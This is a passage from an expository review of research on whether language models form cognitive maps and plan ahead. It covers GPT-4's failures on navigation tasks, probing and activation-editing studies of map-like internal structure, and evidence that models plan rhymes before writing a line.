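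This was a mild intervention. The description reads like a textbook entry and contains no worked example, and the depth-first version even includes a warning that the method does not guarantee the shortest path. GPT-4 did not have to write out the list of places it had visited, which is what prevents loops. The researchers also warned that a very detailed prompt can make a language model carry out an algorithm line by line, like an ordinary computer, and that this would affect how to interpret its success.

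### Invented doors, long ways round and loops

The hardest task was finding the shortest path to a node one cluster away. GPT-4 failed in all 30 runs at temperature 0 and succeeded in at most 10% of runs at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.

On the community graphs, Momennejad and colleagues found three main types of error. The models invented connections, planning routes through doors that the prompt had never mentioned. More than a fifth of GPT-4's four-step plans contained this error. The models also gave needlessly long routes, sometimes passing through several rooms to reach the one next door. Some routes looped back to a room that they had already passed through. One answer could contain several of these errors.

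To check whether the errors arose because the models had lost track of the description, the researchers asked them to list the connections as triples of a starting room, an action and the next room, such as "room 1, open door, room 3". The models did this well, but they contradicted the same connections when they had to use them to find a route.

The paper's argument depends heavily on this contrast, yet the researchers give no score for the lists, and in the final version they say only that "some" models could produce them. Listing connections is also much easier, since it is mostly copying from the prompt. The contrast does rule out that the models had simply misread the building, but it doesn't show whether they lacked any usable representation of the whole graph or had one and used it unreliably.

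### From errors to a missing map

Momennejad and colleagues based the stronger conclusion on their explanation of the successes. The prompt for the two corridors describes both walks from beginning to end. When a reward moves or a door is blocked, the model only has to change one step in a route already given in the prompt. It could do this by remembering routes, as an animal with Tolman's "strip" map does. The community graphs provide no ready-made routes, and the models did much worse on them.

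The researchers reasoned that a system with a cognitive map would not need to have read the whole route. After correctly listing the doors, it would not send a traveller through one that was not on the list. They concluded that the models probably did not understand the underlying structure and so could not plan consistently.

The explanation fits the large effect of the graph and the decline with distance. If complete routes in the prompt are what helps, scores for the two corridors should also fall when the prompt lists only single doors, in random order, but they did not test this directly. In the study, the environments whose prompts give complete routes also have the fewest branches, so either feature could have made them easier.

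### Changes between versions

Some of the disagreement about what the study showed comes from differences between its versions. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) titled an early preprint *Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval: No Emergent Planning*. The version they posted on the preprint server arXiv had the more neutral title, but its supplement kept "No Emergent Planning". Mondal and colleagues, whose team included Momennejad, still cited the study under the old title.

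The claims became milder as well. In the summary of the arXiv version, Momennejad and colleagues flatly denied emergent planning. In the summary of the version for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, they wrote that they "found poor performance" and limited their denial to "zero-shot" planning, without any worked examples in the prompt, and to graphs other than the simpler ones. In the paragraph about the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, they first wrote that applications may benefit from added memory and control, and later that the two brain structures "can inspire" such additions.

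One change went in the other direction. In the arXiv version, the researchers ask why they deny emergent planning despite "high performance" on some tasks. In the NeurIPS version, they changed this to "non-zero performance", though the table of scores is the same.

The later version moves the experiment with search instructions from the main text to the supplement and drops a prompt to draw a text-based map of the environment. Neither version reports a score for the drawing prompt, which is a pity because it would have tested whether a model could put the connections together more directly than any of the questions about money did.

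### Objections to the design

People in the original experiments learned their environments one image or room at a time, and experimenters tested them only after they showed signs of having learned. The language models read a description once. In the arXiv version, Momennejad and colleagues reply that every participant or model had to identify the goal and work out how to reach it, and that presenting the environment in words "sufficiently addresses these differences". In the NeurIPS version, they describe the same solution but no longer call it sufficient.

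The change of format also affects what a revaluation test measures. A language model has both the old and the new description in its context window, so if it fails, it has failed to combine them correctly rather than relied on outdated stored values. The human experiments showed that these tasks measure planning in people who learn from images, but the written versions may not measure the same thing.

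The study also had no human group that answered the written prompts. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledge this in the NeurIPS version, leave the comparison to future work, and write that comparing models with people was never their goal. That is a fair answer on the models' reliability, since a planner that invents doors is unreliable however people perform. It is less satisfactory for the claim about cognitive maps, because nobody knows how well people would do after reading a list of connections between 15 rooms, without pencil and paper. Chrastil and Warren's volunteers often failed to find the right object in the hedge maze, and few psychologists would conclude that they had no map.

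The researchers ran five of the eight models only once per prompt and temperature. They say logistic regression copes well with unequal numbers of runs. This may be true of the averages, but the argument is about consistency, and a single run cannot show whether a model would give the same answer again. In practice, the evidence comes mostly from the three OpenAI models.

The 30 repetitions are weaker evidence than they seem at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. In their follow-up, Mondal and colleagues treated GPT-4's answers at this setting as fixed and ran each problem once. The 30 failures out of 30 on paths to the next cluster are therefore closer to one failure repeated 30 times. The result at higher temperatures, at most three successes in 30, is better evidence that GPT-4 could not do the task.

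### Inconsistent success

Momennejad and colleagues anticipated the objection that the language models solved many of the problems. They answered that the pattern of successes and failures mattered more than the average. But a system that has an internal model but uses it unreliably could produce the same pattern. The researchers note that in earlier work, Dreamer v2, MuZero and PlaNet, three programs designed to learn a model of their environment, also failed to adapt when rewards changed. A system can therefore fail a revaluation test even if it has an internal model.

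The follow-up by Mondal and colleagues adds some evidence on how much GPT-4's performance depended on the prompt. On the difficult 15-room graph, they compared prompts without examples to prompts with two or three solved problems from the same building. With examples, GPT-4's success rate rose from 54% to 91% at finding the larger reward, from 20% to 42% on four-step paths, and from 31% to 54% after the rewards changed. Examples that included intermediate steps raised the rate on four-step paths to 47%. On detours, examples without intermediate steps lowered the rate from 54% to 38%, while examples with them raised it to 69%.

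These tests are small, with about 20 problems for the four-step paths and 13 or fewer for the other tasks, so a difference of one or two problems means little. Still, two solved examples raised the score from 54% to 91%, so the ability was not simply absent. But when the examples came from the small tree instead of the same building, GPT-4 found the larger reward in only 51% of cases, or 65% with intermediate steps. This supports the original conclusion, because most of the improvement had depended on seeing routes through that particular building, as one would expect if GPT-4 was relying on remembered routes.

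Scores alone do not show which account is right. Momennejad and colleagues proposed examining the models' internal representations and attention, much as neuroscientists look for cognitive maps in brain recordings.

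## Whether language models hold map-like structure in their internal states

GPT-4 gave routes through doors that did not exist, but these errors do not show whether it had no map of the building or had one and lost track of its position. If a model's weights are public, researchers can investigate further by reading every vector the model computes, changing it and running the same text again. OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights, so outside researchers have had to do this with other models.

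One method is probing. Researchers collect a model's vectors from many texts for which they know the right answer, such as which room a traveller has reached. They then train a very simple program, the probe, to predict the room from the vector. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the vectors contain information about the room, though the model may never use it.

Interventions deal with this problem. The researcher changes part of a vector, for example by replacing the representation of room 3 with that of room 4, and sees how the model's answer changes. If the model now gives directions from room 4, it was using that part of the vector to keep track of its location. Qin and colleagues prefer this method because the model itself does the decoding, so anything they find is relevant to its answers.

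### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Two teams reached opposite conclusions about the same model, the first by testing the routes it produced and the second by reading and changing its vectors. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers from scratch on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a line of text listing the origin, the destination and the turns as compass directions. The models never saw a map of the street network, which has 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Nearly all the turns they proposed were legal, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest route between new pairs of intersections 97% of the time.

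A language model's ability to produce legal turns is weak evidence that it has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the column still has room. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

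They therefore devised a stricter test, called compression. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination must allow the same continuations, so a model with an accurate map should treat them alike. The random-walk model scored 0.50 out of 1, and the shortest-route model 0.10. The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The drawing had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added errors to genuine routes at the same rate, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional errors did not seem to explain the result. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

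Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the random-walk model's internal states. For each intersection, they averaged the vectors that the model computes when the taxi is there to get a direction for that intersection in the model's vector space. They used these directions to identify the taxi's location on new rides, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

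They then moved the taxi by editing its vector. When the taxi was one turn from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its intersection and added the direction for a different intersection that was also one turn away. The model chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and 0% without the edit. They also found a "goal compass", a part of the vector that encodes which way the destination lies. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

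The model made its mistakes because its internal state represented the wrong intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as directions mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens late in a ride when the destination is still far off, a situation that was rare in training. The direction for another intersection can then become the strongest, and the model picks a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these mix-ups don't lead to an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions.

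In the compression test, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection from the model's vectors for all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including 94 that failed the test. When they kept strengthening the signal for the correct location, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate on detours rose from 63% to 72%. Some failures remained, so losing track of the location may not explain all of them.

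The model trained on shortest routes is a different matter, as the results of both studies show:

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid rides when 75% of turns are random detours | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections readable from the vectors with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |

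The 2024 verdict still looks right for the shortest-route model. It planned excellent routes with a poor map, and replacing just 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid rides from 99% to 69%. The verdict was wrong for the random-walk model, because the researchers had inferred from its bad routes that it lacked a map. Momennejad and colleagues made the same kind of inference about GPT-4. The error about the random-walk model does not show that GPT-4 had a map, since the random-walk model learned one city, Manhattan, from 91 million rides, while GPT-4 had a single description of each building.

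Vafa and colleagues also tested existing language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. Nobody knows whether GPT-4 had a sound representation of the seats and misapplied it.

### Wandering and shortest paths

Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, also found that a model learns a better map from random walks. They trained small transformers, built like OpenAI's GPT-2 with 124 million weights, on four-by-four grids of places. The grid changed every time, as the prompt does for a language model, and its places had new two-letter names. A model therefore could not memorise the layout and had to work it out from the walk in its context window.

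The "foraging" model read random walks of 120 steps, written in the form "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", and learned to predict each next step. Two other models read a walk and then had to give the shortest path between two places. The first trained on walks that visit all 16 places exactly once. The second was a copy of the first, trained further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

In the foraging model, a probe could recover a place's coordinates from the vector for that place, and by layer 8 of 12 it accounted for 93% of the variation in the coordinates. The directions for the grid's two axes were almost at right angles, as on a floor plan.

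To test whether the model had condensed its walk into a position, the researchers erased the vectors of all the earlier compass directions, one layer at a time, and had the model complete loops of 4 to 12 steps. The model almost always failed when they erased the vectors in the early layers. It succeeded every time when they did so at layer 8 or later, so by then it no longer needed the list of moves. With the same erasure, the shortest-path models' accuracy recovered only gradually from layer to layer, which suggests that they kept working out positions from the moves instead of using a finished map.

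The model trained on complete tours scored perfectly on its own task but failed completely when the walk had a different length. On a five-by-five grid, it found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite edge. Further training on random walks raised this to 78%, but the model still depended on the compass directions. The foraging model predicted a legal next step on the larger grid 98.3% of the time.

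The comparison is imperfect because the foraging model learned from every step of its walks, while the others learned only from the short answers at the end, and because the erasure test used a different task for each kind of model. The foraging model had something very like a map, but it never had to find a route to a goal, so Baumgartner and colleagues did not show that the model could use this to plan.

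### Three people and two relations

Findings from small networks trained only on routes may not apply well to general language models. Qin and colleagues studied eleven openly available language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with about 600 million to 70 billion weights. One of the three researchers, the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen, co-wrote the standard theory of how the prefrontal cortex exerts control.

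A typical prompt states that Beth is Alice's daughter and Carol is Beth's daughter, then asks whether Alice is Carol's grandmother. The model has to answer in one word, without a chain of thought. The 14 settings included family trees, company hierarchies, comparisons of age and height, places to the east or west of each other, and networks of genes. Models with more than about ten billion weights reliably inferred the unstated relations in most settings. They did as well with random three-letter strings as with ordinary names, so they were not relying on what they had read about people with those names.

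### Swapping Beth for Eve

The model's vectors form a table with a row for every token and a column for every layer. Qin and colleagues combined parts of several such tables, which is why they call their experiments "mosaic" experiments. The basic one goes like this:

1. Run the model on the statements about Alice, Beth and Carol, and record the table.
2. Run it on the same statements about Daisy, Eve and Fiona, and record that table too.
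3. In the first table, replace the row for the first "Beth" with the row for the first "Eve".
4. Hold this mixed table fixed and ask the model a question.

The purpose was to distinguish two ways of storing a relation. A model might attach the fact to the name, so that Beth's row contains "has mother Alice". Eve's row would then contain "has mother Daisy", and the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother even after the swap. Or it might store the family as three linked roles and attach a name to each. The name "Eve" from Eve's row would then fill the middle role, and her mother would be Alice.

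The models answered as the skeleton account predicts. They treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, and they still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. The answer about Eve's daughter is the strongest evidence, because the second statement still contained Beth's name. When the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B for the name of Alice's daughter, it divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names now belong to the same role.

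A simpler explanation would be that the models store only word order and work out the family afterwards. To test this, the researchers swapped the position information for Alice and Beth in two different ways, but the answers hardly changed.

### A name plus a role

The next experiments showed how a model attaches a name to a role. In most settings and models, it simply adds two patterns together. If a(n, s) is the row for name n in role s, then

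a(n, s) ≈ name(n) + role(s)

If this is right, the difference between two rows for the same name should contain no trace of the name. Qin and colleagues recorded Daisy in the first role in one prompt and in the third role in another, and subtracted:

δ = a(Daisy, third) − a(Daisy, first) ≈ role(third) − role(first)

They then added δ to Alice's row and subtracted it from Carol's:

a(Alice, first) + δ ≈ name(Alice) + role(third)

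a(Carol, third) − δ ≈ name(Carol) + role(first)

The models now answered as if Alice and Carol had changed places in the family. The difference came entirely from prompts about other people, so the part that represents the role must be largely independent of the name. This also helps explain why the models handled invented names so easily.

### Pairwise links or coordinates

The skeleton could take either of the two forms that neuroscientists debate for human maps, coordinates or a graph. A model using coordinates would work out Carol's place in the whole family as soon as it read her name, much as a walker updates their position after each step. A model using a graph would store only that Carol is Beth's daughter, and combine that link with others when a question requires it.

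To decide between them, Qin and colleagues used a second prompt in which Alice has *mother* Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. They took the rows for "has daughter Carol" from this prompt and put them into the table for the original one, where Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The model should then treat Carol as Alice's sister if the rows contained Carol's coordinates, or as Alice's granddaughter if they contained only Carol's link to Beth.

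The models mostly treated her as a granddaughter, so they had stored pairwise links and joined them only when asked. There were exceptions, particularly in family trees. When the researchers moved rows in the opposite direction, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions as if it were using coordinates and others as if it were joining links, from the same mixed table. Both kinds of information may be present, and the researchers do not know why the model uses one or the other.

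Pairwise storage would account for what Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2023, a model that can list every door in a building but cannot chain the doors into a route. The model would have to join the pairs when asked for a route, and each additional link would add work. Qin and colleagues suggest that bigger models and chains of thought may help by adding capacity for this work. They did not test the effect of chains of thought, and they switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode.

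### Planting a false memory

Later tokens get information from the table through self-attention, which turns each row into pairs of keys and values. The key determines when the model retrieves a pair, and the value is the information it retrieves. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model should have to find Beth's role from her name, follow the link to her mother's role, and find the name that belongs there. It therefore needs names in the keys for the first step and in the values for the last.

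Qin and colleagues checked this by replacing selected keys and values with averages over many prompts with different names, which removed the information about names. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later ones, but not with the opposite arrangement. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers could remove names from all but about 1% of the keys and values before performance fell much.

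Finally, they took the values in the models that lead from Alice's role to her name and replaced them with those for Daisy. The models still answered Beth when asked for Alice's daughter, but they answered Daisy when asked for Beth's mother, and no family tree is consistent with both answers.

This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a peculiar error and then produced that error. It also weakens the argument that a system with a usable map would not contradict itself, because the models contradicted themselves after a small change to an otherwise intact structure.

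The experiments are very small, however, with three people and two stated relations, so the longest inference joins two links. GPT-4 also did fairly well on two-step paths in 2023 and struggled mainly with longer ones. No model in these experiments had to choose between routes, avoid going in circles or adapt to a blocked door. Even at this size, the models did not reliably answer "Unknown" in some of the ordering tasks when the statements left a relation open. The results count against the claim that transformers cannot form a map from a description, but they do not show how well a model can use one for a building with 15 rooms.

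### Structure that a model does not use

The prompts about families state each relation outright. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) made models infer the relations from long random walks through a grid, a ring or a hexagonal lattice, with each place named by an ordinary, unrelated word. As a model reads such a walk, its vectors for the words gradually take on the arrangement of the places, so that neighbours on the grid get similar vectors.

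Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced this effect and then tested whether the models could use the map-like structure. They used three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, all openly available, with grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models could usually continue a walk with a legal next word, but they often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. Their vectors mirrored the grid just as well in both cases.

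In a harder task, the model read a walk and then some examples of a rule, such as "go two places down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. Each example paired a starting word with the word at the end of the move. The open models reached about 40% at best on the smaller grid. Some of them scored above 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so those models could learn the rule. Lepori and colleagues call the structure in the vectors largely "inert", meaning that researchers can decode it but the model does not use it for the task.

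The researchers also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models that they tested further were nearly perfect when given the coordinates. They could often state the size of the grid a walk came from, though this is easier than knowing where each word belongs.

Both this study and that of Qin and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B. The model used the structure of a three-person family flexibly, but had great difficulty using the structure of a grid that it had to infer from a walk. These results show that whether a model has a map can depend on the task. The tasks differ in both size and how they present the relations, so the comparison does not show which difference matters more.

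### Writing the map out first

A model can also write out its map as text, then use it when generating every later token. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data* (2024), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained language models to do this before planning a path through a grid with obstacles. The prompt described the grid in text, and only one path led to the goal. The training grids were at most 10 by 10 squares, while the test grids were as large as 20 by 20.

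The "cognitive map" here is a written search. The model lists the possible moves from each square and the squares they lead to until it reaches the goal, then traces the path back. The most successful version, which started the search at the goal, produced a correct complete plan for 76.5% of the test grids. A model that gave its plan directly did so for 19.0%, and one that first wrote out only the path, as an ordinary chain of thought, did so for 26.5%.

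Performance still fell as the problems became harder, but much more slowly than without the map. When the models could move step by step and see the result of each move, the best map-writing version reached the goal in 88.5% of cases. A model trained to explore by depth-first search reached it in 94.5% of cases but took many more steps.

Kim and colleagues could not get the same behaviour by prompting. They gave Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 up to four worked examples of a written map, and none of the models produced useful results. But o1 solved up to 38% of the problems when the examples contained no map, presumably because it had been trained to reason in its own way.

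The trained models show that a transformer can learn a search procedure and apply it to grids larger than any it trained on, without a separate planning module. They do not show that it holds a map in its internal vectors, because the map is written out in the text, much as a person solving a maze with pencil and paper has the maze in front of them.

### Attention and the hippocampus

Transformers are also mathematically similar to some models of the hippocampus. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares them with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a neuroscientific model that learns to predict what an agent will see as it moves around. Suppose the agent sees a cat, goes north and sees a dog, goes east and sees a frog, goes south and sees a pig, and then goes west. It should expect to see the cat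 again, even though it has never gone west from the pig before.

The hippocampal model keeps a code for the current location and updates it with every move. It stores each location code together with what the agent saw there. To make a prediction, it compares the code for the current location with all the earlier ones and retrieves what the agent saw at similar locations. In a transformer, the corresponding calculation is

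retrieved observation = softmax(e Eᵀ / √d) X

Here e is the code for the current location, E is a table of the codes for earlier locations, X is a table of what the agent saw at each, and d is the length of a code. The product e Eᵀ measures how similar the current location is to each earlier one, and softmax turns these similarities into weights that add up to one. After some simplification, the hippocampal model does almost the same calculation, without the softmax.

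Whittington and colleagues trained a modified transformer on many environments. Afterwards, some of its location codes resembled grid cells, and units in its memory resembled place cells. The model's attention compares only location codes and retrieves only observations, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes the two. Like GPT-style models, it can look back only at earlier steps. It computes each location code from the previous code and the latest move, using a learned rule. The position codes in an ordinary language model indicate where a word is in the text rather than where a traveller is in a building.

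They emphasise that their argument rests on the equations, and that similar-looking cells alone would not make the brain closely related to transformers. They also point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so a transformer that processes language may be a better model of areas in the cortex. More recently, *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) presents the analogy as functional and "not anatomical". In its account, both systems combine scattered items into relations and retrieve a context from partial cues.

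The likeness is relevant to Momennejad and colleagues' claim that language models need a hippocampus, because they also used the word as a name for functions. Attention already performs one of those functions by quickly associating and recalling items within the context window. But the equations do not guarantee that an ordinary language model will learn location codes that fit a new building, or use them to navigate it. They also do not describe how lasting memories form. People need the hippocampus for that, and a language model would have to change its weights or store notes outside its context window.

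## What planning is, and signs of looking ahead inside a language model

A system can have a map and never plan with it, like the small transformer that learned its grids from random walks but never had to reach a goal. Planning requires using the map to predict, before acting, what each action would lead to. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) define it slightly more narrowly as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* quotes a shorter definition from reinforcement learning, "trying things in your head". In all three definitions, the choice depends on the predicted consequences, so a different prediction could have led to a different choice.

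### Reaching room 6 without a plan

Suppose a visitor to the building with two corridors walks from the lobby through rooms 2 and 4 to the 50 dollars in room 6. The visitor may have planned this route, but there are simpler explanations. They may be repeating, out of habit, a walk that led to money yesterday, or following a route that someone else wrote on a card. They may be choosing one door at a time by a rule such as "take the higher number", which happens to work here. Or they may say that they will compare the corridors and take the one with more money, but then go through door 2 because it is closer, so what they said has no effect on the choice.

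*Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) lists several such strategies that coexist in the brain and can produce behaviour that looks planned. Hunt, Daw and colleagues write in *Formalizing planning and information search in naturalistic decision-making* that habit appears to be universal among vertebrates, while the evidence for planning seems to come only from mammals and birds.

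A detour test distinguishes a planner from visitors who rely on habit, the card or the rule. If they all hear in the lobby that the door between rooms 4 and 6 has jammed, the planner goes to room 1 for the 10 dollars, while the others still go to room 2.

### How brains plan

With K options at each of N steps, there are K to the power N possible sequences. Three doors in each of ten rooms give 59,049 routes, too many for anyone to consider. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, people reduce the work by dropping sequences that begin badly, and they may look a few steps ahead and then rely on habit to estimate what lies beyond. In one experiment, participants preferred planning fewer steps to planning less precisely.

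In *Planning in the brain* (2022), Mattar and Lengyel reviewed neural and behavioural evidence from several species and found that it fits planning that is "focused, depth-limited, and serial", but that the data were too limited to settle more detailed questions about the algorithm. Some of the most direct evidence comes from rats. When a rat pauses at a fork, activity in its hippocampal place cells sweeps forward along the paths it could take, and these sweeps closely match where it goes next. A short horizon is therefore normal for planning in animals, and finding one in a language model would not show that the model cannot plan.

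Planning may not have to proceed step by step either. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, built a network in which each simulated neuron stands for one place at one future time, such as "room 4, two moves from now". Neurons excite each other if one place can follow the other, and the network receives the rewards as an extra input. In the building with two corridors, activity would at first spread over both corridors and then settle on room 2 after one move, room 4 after two and room 6 after three. The agent takes the first of these moves. Ordinary recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, learned the same solution when trained on tasks with changing rewards. That the prefrontal cortex works this way is still a hypothesis, but the model shows that a system can compare many possible futures at once, without a search,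 and choose its first move based on a reward three moves away.

### Hard cases

A lookup table that always gives the right move does not plan, though whoever compiled it may have. If a door jams, the entries are wrong until somebody rewrites them. A table with entries for every possible arrangement of doors would pass any behavioural test, but it would be far too large to store on all the world's computers combined. Fifteen rooms form 105 pairs, and each pair may or may not share a door, so there are about 4 × 10³¹ arrangements. A system that copes with many new layouts must therefore be computing its answers in some way.

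A chess network can take in a position and produce a move in one pass, without trying out any continuations on a board. It might only be recognising familiar patterns, but it has many layers, and early layers could compute something about later positions that the following layers use. Its games alone can't show which of these is happening, so researchers have to look inside. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess network in 2024. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) compares the finding to a pattern in language models, where upcoming text is easiest to decode from the early and middle layers, and the next token from the last layer. If a representation of a later position causes the network to choose its move, the network plans in the sense used here, even without an explicit search.

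When a person follows a recipe, its author has already done the planning. The cook starts to plan when there are no eggs and they have to work out how a substitute would affect the cake. In 2023, GPT-4 was in a similar position to a cook following a recipe when the prompt spelled out both walks through the building.

*What's the plan?* (2026) calls planning explicit if the plan is part of the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the internal activity. Both can count as planning. A reasoning model that writes out two routes, notes that one is blocked and takes the other has planned, even if it did so only in its written steps. But those steps must affect the answer. If a researcher could reverse the comparison in the text and the model would still choose the same route, the written comparison did not determine its choice.

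### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Implicit planning is the more surprising kind, since a language model produces one token at a time. A rhyming couplet is a convenient test because the second line has to both make sense and end with the right sound. A writer who thinks about the rhyme only at the last word may find that no word fits.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the biology of a large language model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets by examining its features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to roughly one concept. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The sound at the end of the first line had activated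 features for the rhyme, and these had activated features for candidate words.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, which changed the middle of the line as well as its end, so that the wording led up to "habit" instead. They also tried suppressing both words and strengthening a feature for "green" at one token after another, and this affected the final word only when done at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line no longer rhymes, but it leads naturally to the injected word.

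This meets the definition on a small scale, because the model chose earlier words to suit a later one. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning ahead.

### Bigger models look further ahead

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it so that they fit (backward planning). Decoding a future word from the model's activity is not enough, since a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable many numbers ahead without planning anything.

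Their simplest test was the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. In a similar test, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still write "there are 1 dog", so they had the answer but did not use it when choosing the verb. Switching off the features for "accountant" made successful models less likely to write "an". Multiplying the features' activity by five helped models that had failed, including those with 4 and 8 billion weights, which suggests that the mechanism was present but too weak.

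Couplets were harder, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models used the first line's sound to select a rhyme near the end of the second line, without building the line towards it. Only short phrases, such as "in the night", showed signs that a planned word was shaping the words just before it.

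Other studies also find that model size matters, but they differ on where planning begins. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They trained probes to predict the rhyme from the activity at the line break, and compared them with probes at the first word of the new line. The line-break probes' advantage grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, only the largest model showed a clear advantage. But when the researchers swapped the activity between runs, they found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on this information.

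*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports no rhyme plan at the line break in small open models. Interventions at that point did not change the rhyme, though the same interventions redirected it just before the model wrote the rhyming word. The study places the threshold for such planning somewhere between 2.6 billion weights and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. *What's the plan?* presents evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The methods may explain some of this disagreement, since a search based on features can miss a plan that the features do not capture.

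### Which routes a transformer learns to join

A rhyme plan has one target and a few words in between. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied what transformers learn about routes with many steps from next-token training. They trained small transformers on paths through a single network of 100 to 500 nodes. Each training line gave the start, the target and a path between them, and the model then had to produce paths for new pairs of start and target.

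A simple procedure solves this task with two tables. The adjacency table records which nodes have a direct link, and the reachability table records which nodes can eventually lead to which targets. At every step, the procedure picks a node that is adjacent to the current one and from which the target is reachable. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single layer can carry out this procedure. In a simplified version of the model, the probability of going from node i to node k on the way to target t is

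P(k | i, t) = softmax(A(i, k) + R(t, k))

Here A and R are tables of learned weights, and the softmax covers all candidate nodes.

The model learns adjacency (A) well but reachability (R) only partly. It learns that k leads to t if k appeared after the start of some training path that ended at t. It does not join paths to work out what else is reachable. Suppose the training data contain the paths A–B–C and C–D–E but none from A to E. Together they include every link needed to get from node A to node E, but B never appears on a path to E. Asked to go from A to E, the model gives B a high weight because it is next to A, and gives D and E high weights because they appeared after the start of a path to E, but no node has a high weight for both reasons. The model may therefore jump straight from A to D, although no link joins them.

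The experiments matched this analysis. Even in transformers with six layers, accuracy was much lower in most cases when a route required joining several training paths. Invented doors were also among GPT-4's typical errors in 2023, but the comparison is loose because GPT-4's prompt described the buildings, while these transformers had to store one network in their weights.

In the abstract, Wang and colleagues blame "current Transformer architectures" for the failure, but their own explanation suggests that the training is at least as responsible. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss, which is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data. Giving weight to a connection that never appears in the data increases the loss, even if the connection is true. They suggest more varied data or a reward for complete, correct paths, as well as changes to the architecture.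 They left chains of thought and backtracking for future work.

### False first steps

Yan and colleagues offer a different explanation for short-sighted planning. In their account, a model does anticipate its whole response, but it starts from a poor guess because text written by people differs slightly from the text that the model itself would produce. They express this with Bayes' rule, which combines prior expectations with evidence:

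P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

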